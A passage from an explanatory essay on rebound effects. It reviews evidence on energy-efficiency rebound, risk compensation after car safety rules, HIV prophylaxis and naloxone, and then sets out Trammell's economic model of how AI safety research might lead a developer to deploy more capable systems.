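The average also includes a study of 40 regions whose estimates averaged 150 per cent and ranged from minus 2,716 per cent for Brazil to 636 per cent for Indonesia. The review called that range rather implausible, and an average that includes such results is a poor guide to the rebound in any real country.

Two studies deserve more weight than the rest. In the first, Barker and colleagues modelled the energy efficiency policies that the International Energy Agency described in 2006, including the cost of the investments. They estimated that about half of the expected savings would be lost by 2030, mostly because of higher output. They assumed the size of the direct effect rather than measuring it, but they studied policies that governments might really adopt.

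Bruns, Moneta and Stern estimated a rebound of about 100 per cent from monthly and quarterly US data for 1973 to 2016. They predicted energy use, national output and energy prices from past values of all three, then statistically split the prediction errors into independent sources. They treated changes in energy use that were unrelated to changes in output or prices as efficiency gains. Within four years of such a gain, energy use had returned to the level it would have reached without it.

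This method needs few assumptions about how the economy works, and Brockway and colleagues considered it promising. But nobody observes the efficiency gains directly. If people temporarily bought fewer goods that take a lot of energy to make, energy use would also fall and then recover. Counting such episodes as efficiency gains would make the rebound look complete when it was not.

### Why the estimates disagree

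An earlier study that Brockway worked on used two methods to estimate the rebound in the same three countries over the same years, 1980 to 2010. The estimates depended heavily on the method.

| Country | Response of energy use to efficiency | Growth accounting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 54% |
| China | 208% | 77% |

The first method uses a production function fitted to each country's history, and its results are very uncertain. For China, the plausible range started at 55 per cent and had no upper limit. Growth accounting begins by asking how much of a country's economic growth came from better technology and how much from extra workers, machines and energy. The rebound is then

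R = A × (Y₂ − Y₁) × I₂ ÷ [Y₂ × (I₁ − I₂)]

where *Y* is output in each of two years, *I* is energy used per unit of output, and *A* is the share of growth that came from better technology. The top of the fraction is the energy that went into growth due to technology, and the bottom is the energy that the country saved by needing less for each unit of output.

Suppose output grows from 100 to 103 while energy per unit falls by 1.2 per cent, from 1 to 0.988. These are close to the world's average rates since 1971. The energy saved is 103 × 0.012, or about 1.24 units, and the three extra units of output use about 2.96. The rebound is 48 per cent if technology accounts for a fifth of the growth, 80 per cent if it accounts for a third, and 120 per cent if it accounts for half. Changing the share of growth credited to technology can therefore turn a partial rebound into a backfire with no change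 in the energy data.

Economists disagree about *A* because it is the growth left over after they subtract everything they can measure. The formula also treats all growth from new technology as a response to better energy efficiency, so extra output from a new crop variety or better software makes the rebound look larger. Brockway and colleagues nonetheless thought that growth accounting almost certainly underestimates the rebound, because it misses the other ways a rebound can occur and any rebound from improvements within single firms or industries.

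Nobody has settled Brookes's question of how much smaller the economy would be without efficiency gains. Van Benthem found that economic growth in developing countries uses as much energy as it once did in industrialized countries, even though today's technology is far more efficient. A large rebound would explain this, but so would a shift, for reasons unrelated to efficiency, towards goods that take more energy to make.

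The strongest argument for a small rebound is that the best-controlled studies find the smallest rebounds. Davis knew exactly when each household received its washer, and the households had not chosen the model. He found a rebound of a few per cent. Studies of whole economies have no such trial to rely on. The 21 general equilibrium studies all used versions of the function with the adjustable elasticity of substitution, in which the order of combining inputs can affect the result. Their agreement on a rebound above 50 per cent is therefore weaker evidence than 21 independent measurements would be.

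Almost all of these modellers also assumed that efficiency improvements cost nothing, an assumption Besen and Johnson had disputed for appliance standards. Models that leave out the cost of better equipment probably overstate the rebound from regulations and subsidies. Only one of the 21 studies, by Bye and colleagues, included this cost in its main estimate, which was a rebound of 40 per cent.

Other simplifications probably make the rebound look too small. The modellers left out improvements that save labour or materials as well as energy. Even where the direct rebound is low, as with washing machines, the total can be high once indirect effects are added. Barker and colleagues also included the cost of the improvements and still found a rebound of about 50 per cent.

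Good evidence supports a direct rebound of 10 to 30 per cent for driving in rich countries, although Greene's result suggests that it could be lower. For a whole economy, a rebound of about half is a reasonable central guess with a wide margin of error. Energy forecasters need such estimates. Brockway and colleagues examined 15 scenarios for the 2020s, most of them designed to limit global warming. In nine of them, energy use per unit of output falls by more than 2.4 per cent a year, twice the average rate since 1971. Some of the models behind these scenarios leave out most of the ways a rebound can occur, so the projected savings may be too large.

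Rebound in energy use is common and usually partial. It tends to be larger when researchers count more of the economy, though trade between countries can reverse this, and when they allow more time, though rising incomes can offset that. Backfire is still disputed. Brockway and Sorrell's *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* reports a rebound of 100 per cent or more in six of the 33 studies. Scotland's result depended on electricity exports, and China's had a very large margin of error. The evidence that rebound cancels all the energy savings across a rich economy comes mainly from two studies of the United States, by Bruns, Moneta and Stern and by Rausch and Schwerin, which both put the rebound at about 100 per cent.

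## Do people take more risk when they are better protected?

According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government required several safety features in new cars in the mid to late 1960s. These included seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be about 20 per cent higher without such devices. But in 1975 Peltzman argued that regulation had "not affected the highway death rate", which was the result he could put forward "most confidently" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

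### Peltzman's drivers

Peltzman treated driving as a trade-off between safety and driving intensity, his term for speed, thrills and recklessness. Someone who drives harder arrives sooner but is more likely to die. A device that makes crashes easier to survive reduces the danger added by each extra bit of speed, just as an efficient engine reduces the fuel cost of each kilometre. Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that the model implies only that the driver gives back part of the safety gain. It does not predict how much, or imply that he ends up in more danger than before.

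People outside the car have no belt or padded panel, so faster driving puts them at greater risk. Suppose that 35,000 people a year die in cars and 5,000 outside them, roughly the US toll in the 1980s and 1990s. New devices halve the chance that a crash kills someone in the car, but drivers take more risks and have 20 per cent more crashes. Deaths in cars fall to 21,000, while deaths outside them rise to 6,000. The devices save 13,000 lives instead of the expected 17,500, a rebound of 26 per cent. If the devices had cut occupants' risk by only a fifth, a 21 per cent rise in crashes would have cancelled the gain. In both cases, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise by the same percentage as crashes, so researchers often look for risk compensation in those deaths.

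Peltzman used US accident data for 1947 to 1972. He fitted an equation relating the death rate to alcohol consumption, the number of young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend, then used it to project the death rate without the rules. The actual rate was close to the projection. The yearly figures suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more accidents that only damaged property, although a comparison between states did not show this pattern. Peltzman called the offset virtually complete. He attributed part of it to crowding out, because some buyers would have wanted safer cars anyway. In a longer version, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he was more cautious about drivers, calling the evidence "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

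The projection is the weak point, because anything the equation left out that made American roads more dangerous after the mid-1960s would look like risk compensation. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and concluded that the rules had done much to reduce deaths, with little or no evidence of an offset. Vrolix describes a similar study by Crandall and Graham, who extended the series to 1981 and added variables such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved in cars.

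Leon Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) disputed Peltzman's use of published trends. His *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) instead used records of 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Cars built to the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Robertson allowed for the age and type of vehicle, but the people who bought the newer cars may also have driven differently. Even so, these three reanalyses make a complete offset hard to believe.

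### A fixed target for risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman and claimed that in the long run people take enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety gain. He called this *risk homeostasis*, and the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains it by comparison with a thermostat. People have a target level of risk, the amount they will accept for the benefits of driving fast or smoking, and they adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. In this theory, better brakes reduce accidents only until drivers notice that the roads feel safer, just as a draught cools a house only until the heating catches up. According to Wilde, the accident rate per hour of driving therefore depends only on the target. By the same reasoning, if a new cigarette killed half as often, smokers would smoke twice as many. He thought the best way to reduce accidents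 was to change how much risk people want to take, for example by rewarding drivers who avoid accidents.

The usual example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Road deaths and injuries fell sharply at once because the change frightened people into driving very carefully, but within about a year the rates had returned to their earlier level. Wilde also cited a Finnish experiment in which researchers put reflector posts along 548 kilometres of randomly chosen road and left another 586 kilometres without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and accidents per kilometre did not fall.

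Both cases support the idea that people are more careful when they feel in danger than when they feel safe, but neither shows that they aim for a fixed amount of danger. According to Vrolix, critics object that Wilde never explained how people set their target or how anyone could measure it. Without a way to measure the target, someone can always attribute a lasting fall in accidents to a lower target. Wilde made this kind of adjustment himself when he claimed that traffic accidents per head had shown no downward trend over the century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when he thought people's target was lower.

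The theory that people keep their risk at a fixed target also requires them to notice small changes in risk. US road deaths fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1972 to about 11 in 2019, so a typical American now has about one chance in 9,000 of dying on the road in a given year. Few people could notice that risk fall by a tenth, and few would adjust their driving to restore it exactly. Most researchers have dropped the fixed target but still accept that road users adapt to some safety measures, by varying amounts.

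### Seat-belt laws

US states adopted compulsory seat-belt laws at different times, which gave researchers a better test than Peltzman had. New York adopted the first in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had followed by 1997. Researchers could compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not, and so control for anything that affected the whole country in the same year.

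Evans and Graham (1991) did this for 50 states from 1975 to 1987, with a model that allowed for permanent differences between states. As Vrolix reports, seat-belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 per cent, close to what engineers had predicted, and Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis on that basis. But they found some support for Peltzman. In states with *secondary enforcement*, where police can fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for another offence, deaths rose by 3.4 per cent among motorcyclists, 8.7 per cent among pedestrians and 14.3 per cent among cyclists. If occupant deaths fell by 8 per cent from 35,000 and deaths outside cars rose by 10 per cent from 5,000, the 500 extra deaths would offset a little under a fifth of the 2,800 lives saved.

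Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on how many people wore seat belts in each state between 1983 and 1997. States where more people wore belts had more deaths both inside and outside cars, probably because people buckle up where the roads are dangerous. To account for this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, assuming that the timing of the laws had little to do with recent accidents.

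Once they had done this, they estimated that a 1 per cent rise in belt use reduced occupants' deaths by about 0.13 per cent. Deaths outside cars fell by an estimated 0.04 per cent, with a range from a fall of 0.28 per cent to a rise of 0.2 per cent, so the result does not rule out some risk compensation. If the true figure were at the top of that range and belt use rose from 68 to 90 per cent, the government's goal at the time, about 270 more people would die outside cars each year and about 1,300 fewer would die inside them. Even on this pessimistic reading, the extra deaths would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved.

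In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 8 per cent in states with *primary enforcement*, where police can stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt. This result remained unexplained. One would expect compensation to be largest in these states, because belt use rose by 22 percentage points under their laws and by only 11 under secondary enforcement. However, the effect disappeared when Cohen and Einav measured deaths differently, and the increases that Vrolix reports from Evans and Graham were in states with secondary enforcement. If drivers responded to belts by driving worse, the results of the two studies should match more closely on where this happened.

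*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced occupants' deaths by 5 to 9 per cent, while the effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. Deaths outside cars mostly showed no change. But with more weight on populous states, states that tightened enforcement had more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis, so a small offset is still possible.

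The test could also miss some compensation, because someone who drives faster on an empty rural motorway endangers himself and his passengers but hardly any pedestrians. Cohen and Einav estimated that reaching 90 per cent belt use would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. If compensation explained the whole shortfall, the rebound would be 46 to 73 per cent. Cohen and Einav thought the shortfall came from the government's calculation, which was based on belt-wearing among drivers in fatal crashes rather than among all drivers. They also looked at the number of accidents in 17 states over six years and found no significant effect of belt use, though police records of minor accidents are unreliable.

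Tests on individual drivers give mixed results. Vrolix describes a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller in which people who began without a belt drove faster once they put one on. In the Netherlands, Janssen asked people who did not normally wear belts to wear one on a 105-kilometre motorway route. They drove faster, and in a follow-up they still did and were also more inclined to follow other cars closely. But researchers who observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after its belt law, with Nova Scotia for comparison, saw no such change in speed or following distance. The drivers who take more risk may be mainly those whom a law forces to buckle up, a minority too small to affect national statistics much.

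### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They performed well on test tracks, especially on slippery surfaces. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers in the early 1980s randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so that cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars.

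The drivers with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Vrolix reports that they also drove faster, took sharper turns, kept less accurately to their lane, braked very hard more often and forced other road users to take sudden action more often. The researchers attributed this to several mechanisms, including inattention that came from feeling safer and an exaggerated idea of what the brakes could do. Similarly, taxi drivers in Oslo followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds if they had anti-lock brakes and by 2.8 seconds if they did not.

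This is the best evidence for full compensation on ordinary roads. The wider accident record is harder to interpret. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated from early data that cars with anti-lock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often, with little or no net benefit. Farmer and colleagues, as summarized by Vrolix, found that these cars were in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians or people in other cars but more that killed their own occupants, which is the reverse of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

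Drivers' ignorance of how anti-lock brakes work could explain part of this. The brakes shudder, and drivers who do not expect it may lift their foot off the pedal at the worst moment. Others, surprised that they can steer while braking, may steer into a ditch. In a survey by the UK's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), drivers with anti-lock brakes reported fewer accidents the more they knew about the system. Among men up to 55, those who knew nothing about it had about as many accidents as men with ordinary brakes. In the United States, most of the harmful effects that Hertz and colleagues had found in 1995 were no longer statistically detectable in a 2000 study, although rollovers remained more common. This is the pattern we would expect if drivers were learning to use the brakes. In Munich, however, the researchers saw drivers behaving less carefully, which ignorance alone does not explain.

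### Racing drivers

If any drivers take more risk when they are better protected, racing drivers should, because they judge risk for a living. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that drivers in NASCAR, the main US stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' is racin'"*, studied the head and neck restraint that NASCAR made compulsory in late 2001, after Dale Earnhardt died in a crash that February. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased.

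This response was large, but drivers who wore the device were still better off, because they were almost never seriously injured even though they crashed more often. The extra crashes can endanger pit crews and spectators, and they wreck expensive cars, so the size of the rebound depends on whose losses are counted.

### Helmets, pills and an antidote

Bicycle helmets protect the head in a crash but do little to prevent one. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies of whether wearing a helmet makes people ride more dangerously. Eighteen gave no support to the idea, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, people in helmets rode more safely. Careful people are more likely to buy helmets, so this does not show that helmets make people careful, and the difference between buyers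 and non-buyers could hide a small amount of risk compensation.

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, produced more obvious changes in behaviour. The PROUD trial in England, which McCormack and colleagues reported in 2016, enrolled 544 men who have sex with men and gave about half of them the medicine immediately and the rest after a year. The men knew whether they were taking it, which is essential for measuring risk compensation, because people who might be taking a dummy pill don't know whether they are protected and may not change their behaviour. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group, a reduction of 86 per cent. More men in the immediate group reported sex without condoms with ten or more partners, but the two groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections.

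Outside trials, the change in behaviour was larger. Traeger and colleagues (2018) combined 17 studies in which men knew they were taking the medicine, and most of these showed more sex without condoms. The odds of rectal chlamydia were 59 per cent higher, and the link between the medicine and infections was stronger in the more recent studies. In Melbourne and Sydney, Holt and colleagues (2018) found that the share of gay men who always used condoms with casual partners fell from 46 to 31 per cent between 2013 and 2017, as the medicine became common. HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men in New South Wales nevertheless fell by a quarter in the year after the state began supplying the medicine widely.

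HIV infections fell because the pills gave such strong protection. If they cut the chance of infection by 86 per cent, exposure has to rise about sevenfold to cancel the gain. The pills do not protect against other infections, so those rise when people take more risk, as pedestrian deaths do in Peltzman's theory.

Naloxone can revive someone who has overdosed on heroin or another opioid. In the 2010s, many US states passed laws that let people obtain it without seeing a doctor themselves. In a 2018 working paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee compared states that adopted these laws at different times. They found that opioid-related emergency room visits and theft were higher where the laws were in force, while deaths did not fall on average and rose by 14 per cent in the Midwest. They suggested that naloxone made drug use more attractive by making it less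 dangerous. They also noted that people saved by naloxone may go on using drugs, which would increase drug use and later overdoses even if nobody became more reckless.

Rees and colleagues (2019), also comparing states, found that naloxone access laws reduced opioid deaths by about a tenth. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) separated the laws by strength. Deaths fell where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority but not under weaker laws, which may have put little of it into circulation. This could explain much of the disagreement between studies. Fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, also reached different states at different times in the same years, so a small error in adjusting for it could produce either result. Emergency visits are a poor measure of recklessness because they can rise when people who would have died at home survive and go to hospital. The evidence that naloxone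 access backfires is weak, and wide distribution probably saves lives.

### Waiting for behaviour to change

Compensation may take years to appear. People have to notice that they are safer, try something riskier and find that nothing bad happens. The energy rebound in driving also grew with time, and the stronger results in later studies of HIV medicine suggest something similar. A trial of a few months can therefore make a safety measure look better than it turns out to be.

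Measuring for longer can help show whether people gradually take more risk, but other things also change in that time. Seat-belt laws are one of the few cases where researchers have both many years of data and places to compare. Anderson and colleagues found that primary laws reduced occupants' deaths by about 5 per cent in the year they took effect and by about 8 or 9 per cent after four years or more. If drivers had gradually taken more risk in response, the reduction should have shrunk. Rising belt use could have hidden such a decline, but Cohen and Einav found that the laws raised belt use at once and that the effect did not depend on how long a law had been in force.

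The evidence for risk compensation can also weaken over time, as it seems to have done with anti-lock brakes. People may have accidents at first because they have not yet learned to use a new device, and a researcher who measured only those early years would mistake their inexperience for recklessness.

### When does compensation appear?

In a 2000 lecture, James Hedlund described compensation as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. According to Vrolix's summary, Hedlund expected this only when four conditions hold: people notice the safety measure, it affects them physically or in how safe they feel, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, by Bjoernskau, similarly argues that drivers with a motive still need the opportunity.

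| Protection | Do people notice it? | Gain from more risk | Freedom to take it | Compensation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Yes, at first | Small for most drivers | Some, within traffic and speed limits | Little or none |
| Anti-lock brakes | Yes, through the pedal | Time, and fares for taxi drivers | Some | Large in Munich, less clear elsewhere |
| Head and neck restraints in NASCAR | Yes | Prizes and position | Wide | More accidents, far fewer serious injuries |
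| Bicycle helmets | Yes | Small | Little, since legs limit speed | Little or none |
| HIV medicine | Yes, every day | Large | Wide | Fewer condoms, but less HIV |
| Naloxone access | Only if someone nearby has it | Large | Wide | Disputed |

The conditions fit these cases fairly well, but whoever filled in the table already knew the results. Seat belts are the hardest case to explain. Wearers notice the belt, benefit from it and could drive faster if they wished, so their weak response fits the conditions only if they gain little from driving faster. That is plausible, but nobody measured their motives separately from their driving.

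Lund and O'Neill argued in 1986 that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent crashes than for measures, such as seat belts, that make crashes less harmful. A driver notices improved brakes every time he slows down, but he learns nothing about his belt until he crashes. Even if he trusts the belt completely, a crash will still wreck his car and he may lose his licence, so the belt removes only some of his reasons for care. A helmet does the same for a cyclist, who can still break a leg. A racing driver has much less reason to worry about damaging his car, because someone else will repair it.

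An AI developer meets most of Hedlund's conditions. It tests its own models, so it notices when one becomes safer. It can earn more by releasing a stronger system or selling to more customers, and in most countries few rules would stop it. It is less clear that the safety gain affects the person who chooses the risk, because much of the harm from an AI system falls on others. Like a driver who never worried about pedestrians, a developer that cares little about this harm has less caution to give up when its systems become safer. It should therefore compensate less, but only because it was already taking most of the risk.

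## When would a single developer cancel out a safety gain?

In Peltzman's theory, a driver offsets some of his added safety by taking more risks. In 2024 Trammell studied the same effect in an AI developer that has no rivals, judges the danger correctly and would lose everything in a catastrophe. He found that the developer could offset more than the whole safety gain, so that safety research would make a catastrophe more likely. This happens when the developer prefers life without the system to a catastrophe, and fear of a catastrophe is holding it well short of what it would otherwise do.

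### The developer's choice

In Trammell's model, a new AI system either causes a catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or turns out to be safe. The outcome depends on two quantities. *S* is the amount of safety work that people have done, and *C* is exposure, which combines how capable the system is with how widely the developer deploys it. The chance of survival is

survival = e^(−C ÷ S)

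This is the earlier formula for a catastrophe that can happen only once, with *C* ÷ *S* as the cumulative hazard. Doubling exposure doubles the hazard, and doubling the safety work halves it. Some uses of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, so Trammell defines *C* = 0 as the highest level of exposure at which survival is certain.

Capability has no natural unit, so Trammell measures *C* by its benefit to the developer. One unit of *C* is whatever increase in capability or deployment makes a safe outcome better by one unit. A catastrophe counts as zero, and *k* is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore gets *C* + *k* if the system is safe and nothing if it is not, and its expected payoff is

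payoff = e^(−C ÷ S) × (C + k)

If the developer settled its plans first and outside researchers then added safety work, the developer could not change *C* in response, and all of the researchers' work would raise the chance of survival. In Trammell's main version, outside researchers first do all the safety work and the developer then chooses only *C*, so crowding out cannot occur.

Suppose the developer considers raising *C* by a small amount. For each extra unit, the safe outcome becomes better by a proportion of 1 ÷ (*C* + *k*), and survival becomes less likely by a proportion of 1 ÷ *S*. The developer keeps going as long as the first proportion is larger, and stops when the two are equal. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives the same answer:

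e^(−C ÷ S) × [1 − (C + k) ÷ S] = 0, so C = S − k

If *S* is less than *k*, even the first unit of exposure costs more than it brings, and the developer deploys nothing. Otherwise, substituting *S* − *k* for *C* gives

survival = e^(−(S − k) ÷ S) = e^(−(1 − k ÷ S))

As *S* grows, *k* ÷ *S* shrinks towards zero, and survival falls towards e^(−1), or about 0.37.

### How safety work backfires

The table shows the results for *k* = 1. The last column adds a limit on *C*, explained below.

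| Safety work, *S* | Exposure chosen, *C* | Survival | Survival if *C* cannot exceed 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 89 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

At *S* = 0.5 the system is too dangerous to be worth deploying, so nobody is at risk. Guest and colleagues described the same situation, in which a badly aligned system stays in the laboratory. Once *S* passes 1, the developer starts to deploy, and any further safety work lowers the chance of survival.

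If safety work rose from 2 to 10 and the developer kept *C* at 1, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 39.3 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Instead, the developer raises *C* to 9 and the chance rises to 59.3 per cent, a rebound of 167 per cent.

The backfire happens because *k* is fixed. When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of exposure becomes half as dangerous, and the developer raises *C* until *C* + *k* has also doubled, from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* has to triple, from 1 to 3. Exposure triples while safety work only doubles, so the hazard rises.

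The developer is acting in its own interest. Its expected payoff is 1 if it deploys nothing, about 1.2 at *S* = 2 and about 4.1 at *S* = 10, so it accepts a greater chance of disaster in return for a much bigger prize. Other people face the same disaster and may value the prize less. Trammell thought that someone who mainly wants great things for people alive today would tend to work on capabilities, while someone who gives more weight to the distant future would tend to work on safety. A commenter on his analysis doubted this, and thought the two groups want similar things but disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trammell accepted that this disagreement might be the bigger reason for the split. He pointed out that a developer who thinks every system is, say, half as dangerous as it really is would still respond to safety work in much the same way. The response changes if the developer misjudges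 how much each advance in safety achieves.

If the developer thinks life without the system is as bad as a catastrophe (*k* = 0), it sets *C* equal to *S*, and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks life without the system is worse than a catastrophe (*k* < 0), safety work raises the chance of survival.

When *k* is zero, safety measures leave risk unchanged, as Wilde claimed, but the developer isn't aiming for a fixed level of risk, as it would be in his theory. Its risk stays constant only because its gains and losses happen to balance at the same level each time.

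### When the benefits run out

So far *C* could rise without limit, which Trammell regarded as unrealistic. Even if there were no danger, a developer would stop at the point where a larger model or a wider release costs more than it earns. Suppose that point is *C* = 9, which the developer reaches when *S* = 10. After that, *C* stays at 9 and no longer offsets further safety work, so survival rises from 0.41 at *S* = 10 to 0.64 at *S* = 20 and 0.90 at *S* = 90.

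Survival therefore follows a U shape as safety work increases. It starts at 1, falls once the developer begins to deploy, and recovers after the developer reaches the limit. Survival is 0.61 at *S* = 2 and does not return to that level until *S* = 18.

The depth of the U depends on how much the developer hopes to gain. If *M* is the limit on *C*, survival is lowest when *S* = *M* + *k*, where it equals

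lowest survival = e^(−M ÷ (M + k))

If *M* = 9, the system could make life ten times as good as life without it, counting catastrophe as zero. With *k* = 1, survival then falls to 0.41. If the system could make life only a tenth better (*M* = 0.1), survival never falls below 0.91. A chance of catastrophe of up to 9 per cent is still terrible, but a developer that expects modest benefits will take much less risk than one that expects utopia.

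If the limit is sudden, the developer responds fully to safety work until it reaches the limit and then does not respond at all. Trammell thought the change would be smoother in practice. As a developer approaches the most useful system it could deploy, each extra bit of benefit takes a larger increase in capability and brings more danger. The developer therefore always stops slightly short of that system, and a further safety gain always leads it a little further, but the rebound is small near the limit.

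Trammell suspected that distance from the limit explains why risk compensation is large in some activities and small in others. In NASCAR, driving slightly faster can noticeably improve a driver's chance of winning, so one who is holding back for safety has a lot to gain from a safer car. An ordinary driver gains less from speeding. An airline passenger would gain almost nothing from a reckless flight beyond a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved.

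Heroin is further from its limit than any of these. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but fewer people use it, presumably because it is so much more dangerous. It also kills fewer people. Trammell thought that if someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does today. This is only a thought experiment, and the prediction depends on how many people avoid heroin for reasons other than the danger, such as the law.

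### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell also explained the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes on a fixed budget. To get people to eat more carrots, a government pays for better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. The shopper then buys more carrots, but she may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. If she sees them as interchangeable, she will switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes. If she likes a stew with a fixed ratio of the two, she will spend some of the money she saved on potatoes.

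An AI developer faces a similar trade-off between exposure and survival. If *S* doubles, the developer can have twice the exposure at the same chance of survival. Safety work therefore lets it gain capability with less added risk, but does not reduce the capability it must give up to improve its chance of survival. A government that funds safety work to improve survival is instead making it less risky to add capability.

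When *k* is zero, the developer's payoff is survival multiplied by *C*. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, like the one Saunders used for energy. A shopper with such preferences spends the same share of her budget on each good whatever the prices, so cheaper carrots do not affect how many potatoes she buys. Similarly, making capability less risky does not affect survival. When *k* is positive, capability and survival are closer substitutes, and the developer gives up some survival to get more capability.

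This is the same elasticity condition that determines whether an efficient car burns more fuel, because exposure rises by *S* ÷ (*S* − *k*) per cent for every 1 per cent increase in safety work. That figure is more than 1 whenever *k* is positive.

### Does the result depend on the formula?

Saunders's results depended heavily on which equation he chose, which raises the question of whether Trammell's result also depends on his survival formula. Trammell showed that safety work acts as a price cut for capability under many other survival formulas too. For this to hold, the developer must be able to multiply its exposure after a safety gain by some factor, the same at every starting point, and keep its old chance of survival.

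A reader objected that, in the original formula, danger rises steeply from the first unit of exposure. One example therefore sets survival at 1 − *C*² ÷ *S*, so that small deployments add hardly any risk. With *k* = 0, the developer again keeps survival constant, this time at two thirds. With *k* = 1, survival falls from 0.80 at *S* = 5 to 0.73 at *S* = 33, so safety work still backfires, but less severely than under the original formula.

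Trammell also gave *S* ÷ (*C* + *S*) as an example formula for survival and wrote that all his results hold for it, which is not quite right. With that formula, danger grows so slowly at high exposure that, once *S* exceeds *k*, the developer always gains by raising *C* and will do so without end unless *C* is limited. If the limit is 9 and *k* = 1, the developer switches from *C* = 0 to *C* = 9 as *S* passes 1. Survival still follows a U shape, but it drops suddenly from 1 to about 0.10 before climbing to 0.50 at *S* = 9.

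The result fails if safety work makes modest systems safer but leaves the next step up just as dangerous. In the original formula with *k* = 1 and *S* = 4, each unit of exposure adds 0.25 to the hazard, the developer chooses *C* = 3, and survival is 0.47. Suppose a new method halves the hazard from the first three units but doesn't change the hazard from later ones. A fourth unit is as dangerous and as rewarding as before, so the developer stays at 3. Survival rises to 0.69, and the rebound is zero. In Trammell's terms, this kind of work lowers the price of survival.

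Safety work cannot have this effect at every level of exposure. Survival is already certain at *C* = 0, so safety work can't improve it there. The improvement must therefore grow, on average, as exposure rises from zero, and over that range safety work encourages higher exposure. Whether it still does so at the level the developer chooses depends on the method. A technique that catches the mistakes of today's chatbots but fails on much more capable systems would cause less compensation than one that works equally well on both.

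### Seventy years of flying

Trammell thought aviation showed the U shape, in which survival falls and then rises as safety improves, so the number of deaths should rise and then fall. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety gains made flying common enough for many people to die in crashes, and later gains brought the number of deaths down.

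Airlines had about one accident for every million miles flown in 1928 and 1929. At that rate, today's industry would have about 7,000 fatal accidents a year. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) puts the actual average for 2020 to 2024 at 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year.

As planes became safer, people flew much more. Airline traffic outside the Soviet Union grew from 17.4 billion passenger miles in 1950 to 237.4 billion in 1970, according to *World Air Travel Demand, 1950-1980*. Deaths per passenger mile would have had to fall almost fourteenfold to keep total deaths level. They evidently did not fall fast enough, because the 1970s became the deadliest decade in civil aviation history.

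The table shows the risk of flying and the number of deaths from that peak onward. The risk figures come from a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, described in MIT News' *Study*, and include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The death figures are annual averages calculated from records at the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives in Geneva.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Deaths a year, all larger aircraft |
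|---|---|---|
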